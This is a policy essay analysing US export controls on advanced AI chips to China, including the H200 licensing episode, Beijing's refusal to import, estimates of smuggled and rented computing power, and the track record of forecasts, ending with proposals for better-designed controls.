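Many members of Congress had opposed the H200 sales from the start. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill requiring the government to notify Congress before AI chip sales to adversaries, much as it does for arms sales (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval*, 2025). The bill would cover any chip at least as capable as the H20. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, despite opposition in the White House (Roll Call, 2026). A week earlier, Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, had told the committee that the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026).

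The administration was divided too. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China in May, August and November 2026, but that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled. The article relies on six unnamed sources, and the Commerce Department denies part of it. Lutnick reportedly warned that the measures would start a trade war, and others in the administration replied that China was already doing what he feared. BIS announced its rule on rented computing less than two weeks after the November meeting, shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*).

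Mast published the licence figures on 19 November. The documents include requests by Nvidia to sell through companies that may be fronts for smugglers, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". But on 29 November Kevin Hassett, another of Trump's economic advisers, said the controls would be "tightened up" if the most advanced chips turned out to have reached China, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026).

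Huang testified in both houses of Congress in early December. At the Senate hearing, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

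Huang still argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). Congress may well side with Amodei. Michael McCaul, a senior House Republican, expects bipartisan support for new chip legislation in the next Congress (Tao, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, 2026).

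### Rare earths and the trade truce

These decisions were also part of a wider trade dispute in which China had strong leverage. In April 2025, days after Trump announced much higher tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of magnets. China agreed in June to approve exports faster, and US officials later described the resumption of H20 sales as part of that deal.

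In October 2025, shortly after the US issued its Affiliates Rule, China extended its controls to more metals and to some foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. The controls on foreign products were China's version of the American foreign direct product rule. Under the Busan truce, China suspended the October controls for a year and the US suspended the Affiliates Rule.

The truce restrained Washington in other ways. Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, reported that when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, asked lawmakers for more enforcement money, BIS had not changed the Entity List for eight months. Some companies that BIS might otherwise have listed could therefore keep buying American goods.

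Reuters says the two governments negotiated the H200 arrangement, but Huang had also lobbied for it for months, so it is hard to tell how much the rare earths contributed. If Beijing did bargain for the H200, its refusal to let the chips in is odd. It may have wanted the option to buy the chips more than the chips themselves, or cared more about other concessions. In the 2025 talks it had asked for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have let Huawei make more chips of its own.

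Rare-earth controls can increase China's computing power only indirectly. They make US export controls more harmful to the United States and can lead it to relax them, which lowers D, the number of chips denied to China. Supporters of tight controls have tended to count the chips and leave out this harm. But China was also retaliating against tariffs, so only part of the harm is due to the chip controls.

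### Whether renewed sales slowed Huawei

There is no sign that the H20 and H200 sales slowed the move to Chinese chips. Huawei's AI chip sales have kept growing quickly.

But too few chips arrived for a proper test. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so 89,000 of them provide about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added about two thirds of Huawei's expected output. IFP estimated that a million H200s would provide four times as much computing power as China could manufacture itself that year. Under Epoch AI's later and higher forecast, they would provide slightly more than Huawei alone would produce.

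Even large imports of Nvidia chips might not have reduced Huawei's output soon, because Huawei can sell every chip it makes. The imports would first have lowered Huawei's prices and shortened its waiting lists, and developers with Nvidia chips would have had less reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's. Those effects could still slow Huawei later.

Some Chinese analysts expect the latest halt to have the opposite effect. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Tao that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips, because companies that had planned to run their models on H200s now need other hardware. Tao writes for Global Times, a state-run newspaper that often presents American restrictions as self-defeating, but the prediction is reasonable for chips used to run models. Xiang Ligang, an industry expert quoted in the same article, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American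 models to last for quite some time, partly because large training clusters cost so much.

### Why Beijing said no

One explanation is that Beijing had already learned from the controls not to rely on American chips. Washington had reversed its policy on the H20 twice in four months, so Chinese officials had good reason to assume H200 sales could end just as suddenly. On this view, new licences could never repair the damage. Before the controls, Chinese companies bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia and Beijing let them, although it was already subsidising China's chip industry.

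The other explanation is that Beijing would have protected its chipmakers anyway once they had something worth protecting. It had wanted self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2006 and had kept foreign payment card networks out to help UnionPay. When the controls began, Huawei's chips were too weak and too few to replace Nvidia's, but by 2025 they were good enough for many uses.

The way Beijing limited H200 imports looks more like protection for Chinese chipmakers than a response to fear of a US cut-off. A chip keeps working after it arrives, even if Washington bans the next shipment, so a buyer who fears a ban should stock up, as Chinese companies did with Samsung's memory in 2024. Fear of a cut-off gives Beijing a reason to develop domestic chips, but no obvious reason to leave 600,000 American chips in a warehouse. The reported preference for using Chinese chips to run models also looks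 like protection, because it reserves for Chinese companies the part of the market where they compete best.

On the other hand, Huawei gains little from protection while it is sold out, and Chinese AI companies suffer heavily from it. A government that cared only about its industry's profits would probably have let in more H200s during the shortage. Beijing may fear that its developers will never leave Nvidia's software unless they have to, and earlier American bans would have made that dependence look more dangerous. If so, the American controls were part of the reason Beijing chose protection.

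Better evidence could separate the two explanations:

- **Chips Washington never restricted.** If officials push companies just as hard to replace ordinary American chips for cars and computers, they are probably protecting the industry in general. If they concentrate on products that Washington has cut off before, the controls are the likelier cause.
- **A credible promise of supply.** Washington could commit to several years of licences that are hard to revoke. A large rise in Chinese imports would support the first explanation, and continued limits would support the second.
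- **Changes in Huawei's output.** Protection should get stricter as Huawei becomes able to meet more of the demand, whatever Washington does. Distrust should vary with American policy.
- **The graphics cards.** The RTX Pro 5500 presumably competes with Chinese chips for running models. If Beijing lets in 3 million of them, it can't be trying very hard to protect that market.

Internal Chinese documents would be better than any of these, but few become public.

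Neither explanation supports the case Huang made to Trump and Lutnick. According to Caputo and Curi, he largely persuaded them that selling older chips would keep China dependent on the United States and stop it from developing alternatives. That works only if Beijing allows the dependence, as it did before 2022. An offer to sell in 2025 was not enough to make Beijing allow it again.

The second explanation also weakens one argument for the American controls. If Beijing would have kept most of Nvidia's chips out by 2026 anyway, the controls no longer deny China as many chips as their supporters think.

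### Lost revenue and American research

Critics of the controls also argue that American chip companies need Chinese revenue to pay for research. ITIF estimates that in a full decoupling, where these companies lose all their sales to China, they would lose $77 billion in revenue in the first year. They spend a little under a fifth of their revenue on research. If they cut research in proportion, they would spend about $14 billion a year less on it.

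Full decoupling would go far beyond the present controls, which still let American companies sell China most of their chips for phones, cars and ordinary computers. The model is a useful warning about what broader restrictions might do, but it does not estimate what the AI chip controls have cost.

Lost Chinese sales don't seem to limit Nvidia's research. In the three months to July 2026, the company had revenue of $96.2 billion, adjusted operating expenses of $8.2 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $64 billion. Research is part of those expenses, so Nvidia could have doubled its research budget and still made more than $55 billion. Revenue rose to $115.8 billion the following quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up 2 percent of it.

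A CSIS study of about thirty chip companies found no harm to innovation from the controls. This is evidence against a large effect across the industry, but thirty companies are too few to rule out a small one. Rapid growth in demand for AI in those years may also have hidden some damage. The American suppliers in the firm-level studies lost revenue and staff when they lost Chinese customers, and most companies don't have Nvidia's profits to absorb such losses.

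Nvidia could replace its Chinese customers because it had more orders than it could fill. IFP found shortages at every main stage of production in 2026. TSMC's chief executive said demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was about three times what it could supply. All three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold their whole output for the year. Huang said in March that Nvidia would sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest generations of chips through 2027 and still not meet demand.

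Under these conditions, each H200 made for China leaves less memory for other chips. The H200 uses the same type of memory as the B200, a newer and faster chip. IFP calculates that the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 units of computing power (0.75 × 2.3) for each unit China gained. This assumes that memory makers cannot raise their output. If IFP is right, new H200s made for China would fail BIS's test, because they would reduce the supply to American customers.

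Lost Chinese sales may still be a real loss for whoever owns the H200s already made and held in Hong Kong, up to about $16 billion at the reported price. Sales of the H100 and H200 outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as customers moved to newer chips. But the owner could probably sell many of the Hong Kong chips elsewhere at a discount, since the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025.

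The larger risk for American companies comes later, if supply catches up with demand. Nvidia will then want its Chinese customers back, but Huawei may already have taken many of them.

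## What the cases share, where they differ and how well they were predicted

Beijing's refusal to let in most H200s was one of many responses to chip policy that governments had not planned for. The table compares the main ones.

| Intervention | Who responded | How fast | Leak or new capability | Denied supply replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 price floor on Japanese memory | Smugglers; Korean memory makers | Months; several years | Leak, then new capability | Not measured |
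| 2007 rule and the Entity List | Chinese importers and suppliers; Beijing, with subsidies | One to six years | More research; output not measured | Less than half, for imports under the 2007 rule |
| Limits on chipmaking machines | Toolmakers in the EU, Japan and Singapore; Chinese toolmakers | About eight months; several years | Leak, then new capability in older tools | All of it by value, but no EUV machines |
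| Limits on Nvidia's chips | Nvidia | Almost at once | Leak | Most under the 2022 limits, much less after 2023 |
| Bans on dies and memory for Huawei | Intermediaries; Samsung | Weeks, for memory | Leak | Enough memory for about 1.6 million Huawei chips |
| Bans on finished chips | Resellers; cloud companies abroad | Months | Leak | About 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 |
| All the controls on Huawei | Huawei, SMIC, Chinese memory makers and Beijing | Three to seven years | New capability | About a tenth in 2026, counting only fully Chinese chips |
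| Dutch order on Nexperia | Beijing; Nexperia's Chinese side | Four days; about a year | Retaliation, then a second supply chain | The order denied China no chips |
| Renewed sales of the H20 and H200 | Beijing | Weeks | Refusal to buy | Few of the approved chips arrived |

Smuggling developed much faster than domestic production. Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when BIS stopped sales of the H800. By early 2024, according to Allen's industry sources, large operations were already smuggling H100s. Chinese companies took years to make their own substitutes in volume. Nexperia's Chinese side needed only about a year to do so, but it makes simple chips and already had the packaging plant.

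### What determines the response

The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single case, where most other things were equal. For example, DRAM prices jumped after the 1986 agreement but EPROM prices did not, because EPROM buyers had more suppliers outside Japan.

Chinese toolmakers faced the same rules and had the same customers for every type of machine. They won 40 percent of the home market in etching and deposition, but SMIC is still testing a Chinese immersion lithography machine. How hard a product is to copy seems to matter more than how much customers want a substitute.

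ASML's sales to China show how allies' restrictions can strengthen US controls. The Dutch government blocked EUV sales from the start, and no Chinese foundry has an EUV machine from ASML. The government restricted the older immersion machines later and less strictly, and Chinese companies bought about 90 of them in 2024 alone.

Advance warning gives buyers time to stockpile, as they did with Samsung's memory. The November 2026 rule came with almost no warning, and the first reactions were different. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks reportedly put loans for related projects on hold, and data centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their Nvidia chips. These reactions cover only a few weeks, though, and smugglers needed several months to adapt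 to the 2023 rule.

The effect of guaranteed demand is harder to isolate. AI Central reports that Shanghai and other cities began to require state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese companies. Rules like this keep customers buying from Huawei even when Washington allows exports of better chips. But the private companies that lost access to American goods in 2007 did more research without any such guarantee. Guaranteed demand probably matters most for expensive factories, which need years of orders to pay for themselves.

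These conditions fit the cases partly because they come from the same cases. A fair test needs new ones, and two are coming up.

The November rule restricts rented computing in other countries but apparently not in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. There are many suppliers and nothing to copy, so Chinese customers should move some of their work to American data centres within months. Huawei's output should hardly change in the first year, because the supply of memory chips limits it. If Huawei's output jumps and rentals don't shift to the United States, this explanation is wrong.

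The other test would be an allied ban on selling and servicing immersion machines, as the MATCH Act originally proposed. Few companies make these machines, and they are very hard to copy, so China would probably stockpile parts first and then struggle to expand its advanced production for several years. Steady growth at SMIC without ASML's engineers would count heavily against the argument that machines are the best thing to control.

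### Two estimates of China's computing power

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published two estimates of China's total AI computing power in 2026. Aqib Zakaria counted the chips, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China's AI services would need, and they compared results only after both had finished.

Zakaria's count was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Corvino's article puts the same count at about 2.7 million.

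| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

The first and third rows rely mostly on company reports and Epoch AI's data. For the other rows, Zakaria gave each uncertain quantity a range and had a computer draw values from those ranges many thousands of times. A single news story can change the results substantially. When prosecutors made the Supermicro case public, his central estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

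Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk starts with demand:

1. Running all of China's AI services, from chatbots to video surveillance, takes about 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock.
2. Chips assigned to this work are busy about 55 percent of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
3. Chinese developers use about 298 million chip-hours a year for training and research. Corvino scaled this up from DeepSeek's figure for V3, which he raised by half because he thinks Chinese laboratories report too little.
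4. A training chip that runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation provides 2,336 hours, so China needs about 128,000 of those.
5. Together that makes about 558,000 chips. Corvino assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China owns are working at any moment, and divides by 0.2 to get 2.8 million.

The last step probably counts idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. If 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment, the total is the number of working chips divided by 0.2. About 280,000 chips are working, made up of the 237,000 from the first step and a third of the training chips. That gives a total of 1.4 million, half of Corvino's figure. His range of 10 to 30 percent for the share of working chips would give 0.9 to 2.8 million instead of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

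The close match between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino himself acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Epoch AI's research supports the part of Zakaria's count that covers chips inside China. Without the rented chips, his total is 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the 20 million that Epoch AI thinks the leading designers had produced. Epoch AI used customs records and production data to find that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in China. The two percentages are close partly because Zakaria took many of his figures from Epoch AI.

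A reader commenting on Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 provides about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) on 16-bit numbers. If officials also measured performance on 16-bit numbers, that total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. China probably had between 1.5 and 2 million H100-equivalents within its borders by then.

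### Denied, rerouted and domestic supply

Zakaria's count allows rough estimates of denied imports (D), rerouted supply (R) and extra domestic output (S) from the start of the controls to the end of 2025.

The chips that Nvidia and AMD adapted to the limits provided about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled and rented chips bring R to 1.9 million. Huawei's chips add another 700,000, most of which also count toward R because the chips contained foreign dies and memory. That leaves only about 200,000 for S, from other Chinese designers, and some of those would have existed without the controls.

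Nobody can observe D, but it is possible to calculate how large it must be for the controls not to have backfired. The assumption most favourable to the critics is that every chip China obtained after October 2022 was a response to the controls. Under that assumption, R and S total about 2.8 million chips, or 14 percent of the world's 20 million. Leaving efficiency gains aside, the controls had therefore backfired by the end of 2025 only if China would otherwise have bought less than 14 percent of the world's supply.

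If China would have bought 20 percent of the 20 million, about its share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, D is 4 million and China ended up 1.2 million H100-equivalents short. But China's share might have fallen even without the controls, because American companies' spending on AI has grown so fast. The 20 million also include Google and Amazon chips, which Google and Amazon mostly keep for their own data centres.

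| Term | Central estimate (millions of H100-equivalents) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Denied imports (D) | 4 | 2–5 |
| Rerouted supply (R) | 2.6 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Extra domestic output (S) | 0.2 | below 0–0.9 |
| Efficiency gains (E) | unknown | unknown |

The range for R is too wide because it adds up the low ends and the high ends of its parts. R and S can't both be at the top of their ranges, since Huawei's chips count only once. A high R also implies a high D, because people who paid smugglers' prices would have bought at least as many chips openly. On the central figures, China has 70 percent of the computing power it would have had without the controls. To make up the difference, the shortage itself would have to lead its engineers to get 43 percent more work out of each chip.

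D is the least certain term, and better records would not make it more certain. Of the quantities that could be counted, rented computing is the least known. Zakaria calls it "the mother of all uncertainties", and King's upper limit for it, 9 million, is more than three times China's entire estimated stock.

Estimates of smuggling are also still changing. Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with its server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. That is well above Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, but within its range. Part of their evidence is that customs figures imply prices of $350,000 to $450,000 each for servers from Indonesia and Malaysia, which fits AI servers but not ordinary ones.

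Other news points to less smuggling. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia now says it has found "substantially" all of the chips Megaspeed bought, including most of the 50,000 it could not find before. That would remove a large part of the known cases behind Epoch AI's estimate. But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Allen also testified that smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection, so even a complete count would not rule out smuggling. Grunewald still thinks smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, close to the 52 percent that Zakaria's figures imply.

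In 2026, Huawei's fully Chinese chips should add about 500,000 H100-equivalents, so S is no longer negligible. But D has also grown, to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents for that year alone, assuming China would have bought 20 percent of Nvidia's output.

### The record of forecasts

In the first half of 2026, Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s that year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 percent to come from legally imported H200s, 25 percent from Huawei chips made in China, and most of the rest from smuggling. A B300 has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so his forecast implies about 480,000 H200s and Huawei chips equal to about 200,000 H100s.

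Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Based on Nvidia's accounts, the company sold at most about 120,000 to Chinese customers, some of which may still be in Hong Kong. The H200 brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (凤凰网, 2026), which is fewer than 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter, or about 89,000 more at the same price.

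The forecast was therefore at least four times too high for the H200 and, if Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents is right, more than four times too low for Huawei. These errors largely cancelled out, since Huawei's chips and the H200s together come to roughly 0.9 to 1 million H100-equivalents, against a forecast of 800,000 from all sources. Smuggled chips will add to that, but the total may well fall within Grunewald's range.

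Some other forecasts were more accurate. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expected China to stay at least one generation behind in hardware. They were answering Jensen Huang, who had just said that China was "very, very close". They also thought Chinese chips might match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation, but Huawei's best 2026 chip has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. The Institute for Progress argued that Beijing would probably create artificial demand for Huawei by restricting American chips, so US sales would do little to hold Huawei back.

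McGuire warned in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, so the prediction was never tested.

| Date | Forecast or claim | Outcome so far | View of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US officials: Nvidia will need years to design a chip for China | Nvidia had one almost at once | Too low |
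| 2025 | US Commerce Department: China will make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 | Huawei made about 800,000, many with foreign dies | Too low |
| July 2025 | Huang: China is "very, very close" | Huawei produces less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Too high |
| July 2025 | Blablová and Rahman: China stays at least a generation behind | Huawei's 2026 chip has half the computing performance of an H100 | About right |
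| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues: Huawei makes about 300,000 chips in 2026 | Epoch AI expects 1.5 million | Too low |
| 2025 | White House officials: Huawei can make a few million 910Cs in 2026 | Epoch AI expects 430,000, and 1.5 million chips of all types | Too high |
| 2025 | Institute for Progress: Beijing will protect demand for Huawei | Beijing kept out most H200s | About right |
| First half of 2026 | Grunewald: H200s supply 60% of China's new computing power | At most about 12%, even leaving out smuggled chips | Too high for the H200, too low for Huawei |

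The errors ran in both directions. These forecasts can't establish a general bias, because the list is short and limited to forecasts that attracted attention, and the 2026 outcomes are estimates.

In each forecast that missed, the forecaster expected one party to carry on as before. The officials of 2022 did not expect Nvidia to redesign its chips so quickly. Patel and colleagues understood Huawei's memory shortage very well but did not expect Huawei to design a chip around slower memory. Grunewald's forecast of legal imports would have made sense if Beijing had wanted the chips.

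Forecasts of chip production or sales for the next year were often wrong by a factor of four or five. Forecasts of Huawei's position relative to Nvidia were much more reliable because the gap is so large. If an estimate puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's and is four times too low, the true figure is still only 16 percent.

### Uncertainty about lifting the controls

The forecasting record supports critics' claim that governments can't foresee how the market will respond to chip restrictions, but not their conclusion that governments therefore shouldn't impose them. Suppose a control denies China 100 units, and the responses restore anything from 20 to 140 units with equal probability. China then loses 20 units on average, and the control backfires one time in three. A policymaker may reasonably accept or refuse that gamble. To decide, they need to know the average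 effect and how bad each outcome would be, which they can't learn just from knowing that the response is unpredictable.

Lifting a control is also an intervention, and its effects have been just as hard to predict. The White House approved the H200 partly to keep Chinese companies on American technology. In January 2026, the same month BIS opened the licensing route, Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the chip, according to AI Central. Few people at the White House seem to have planned for 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

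Other kinds of loosening could go wrong in the opposite way. If Washington let China buy high-bandwidth memory freely, Huawei might make several times as many chips as it does now. The loosening would then have helped create the strong competitor to Nvidia that critics of the controls warn about. Huawei might instead lose its protected market if Beijing let Nvidia back in, but the H200 case gives little reason to expect that.

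Lifting the controls would not bring back the market of 2021 either, because the factories and software that the controls prompted would remain. The critics' argument would have been stronger in 2022, when the US government was deciding whether to impose the controls.

Selling too freely and restricting too much can both be hard to undo. Washington can grant a licence next year that it refuses this year, but it can't take back a chip that has arrived in China, which favours caution about selling. But a control can have permanent effects too, such as a Chinese factory that nobody would have built without it. Which mistake is worse depends again on when computing power matters most, because an exported chip is useful for perhaps four or five years, while a competitive Chinese chip industry could last for decades.

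### Making policy without good forecasts

A government can't avoid unforeseen responses, but it can choose controls that leave less room for them. EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory have few suppliers and are hard to copy, so a short list built around them is easier to enforce than a long one that also covers millions of finished chips. Each item still has to be defined broadly enough that companies can't easily design around it. In 2022 BIS defined AI chips so narrowly that Nvidia got around the rule by changing one feature.

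Allies need to agree on controls before they are announced, and their rules need to take effect on the same day. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their controls in the second half of 2023, nine to eleven months after the American ones, and Chinese chipmakers used the gap to stockpile chipmaking machines. Long talks also leak, which leads buyers to stockpile. Washington may have to choose between a complete coalition and a surprise. For machines, the coalition looks more valuable, because a few foreign companies can replace whatever American ones stop selling.

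Reversible steps are attractive when nobody knows what will happen. In one respect the H200 licences worked as a low-risk experiment, since the US learned Beijing's position while few chips reached China. It would have learned much the same by licensing 50,000 chips first, and fewer would have gone unsold.

But when controls are easy to reverse, Chinese companies have little reason to rely on a licence that Washington may withdraw at any time, a drawback policymakers tend to overlook. This was part of the critics' argument from the beginning, and the H20 case supported it. A rule that states in advance what would change it is better than one that depends on trade talks. For example, Washington could promise to review its limits on a chip once Chinese companies can make an equivalent in volume. Buyers could plan around that, and the control would end when it no longer denied China much.

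Better measurement would probably bring the most benefit for its cost. Zakaria asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their computing serves companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but the government still has no such rule. The November 2026 rule may provide some of this information, because data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale now have to apply for licences. BIS should learn from the applications who many of the customers are and how much computing they use, though not what happens in American data centres.

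With each new rule, BIS could also publish a forecast of how many chips the rule will deny China, how many China will get by other routes, and by when. A year later, anyone could compare the forecast with what happened. This would be awkward for officials and sometimes give smugglers a hint. But the officials who wrote the 2022 rule knew within two months that it wasn't working, and BIS took another ten months to change it. That delay would have been harder to defend if a published forecast had already been plainly wrong.

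The current rule offers a chance to try this. BIS issued it as an interim rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies and researchers can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The firm suggests that they address, among other points, the limit on how much computing a data centre may provide to Chinese companies. BIS could explain how much rented computing it expects that limit to stop.
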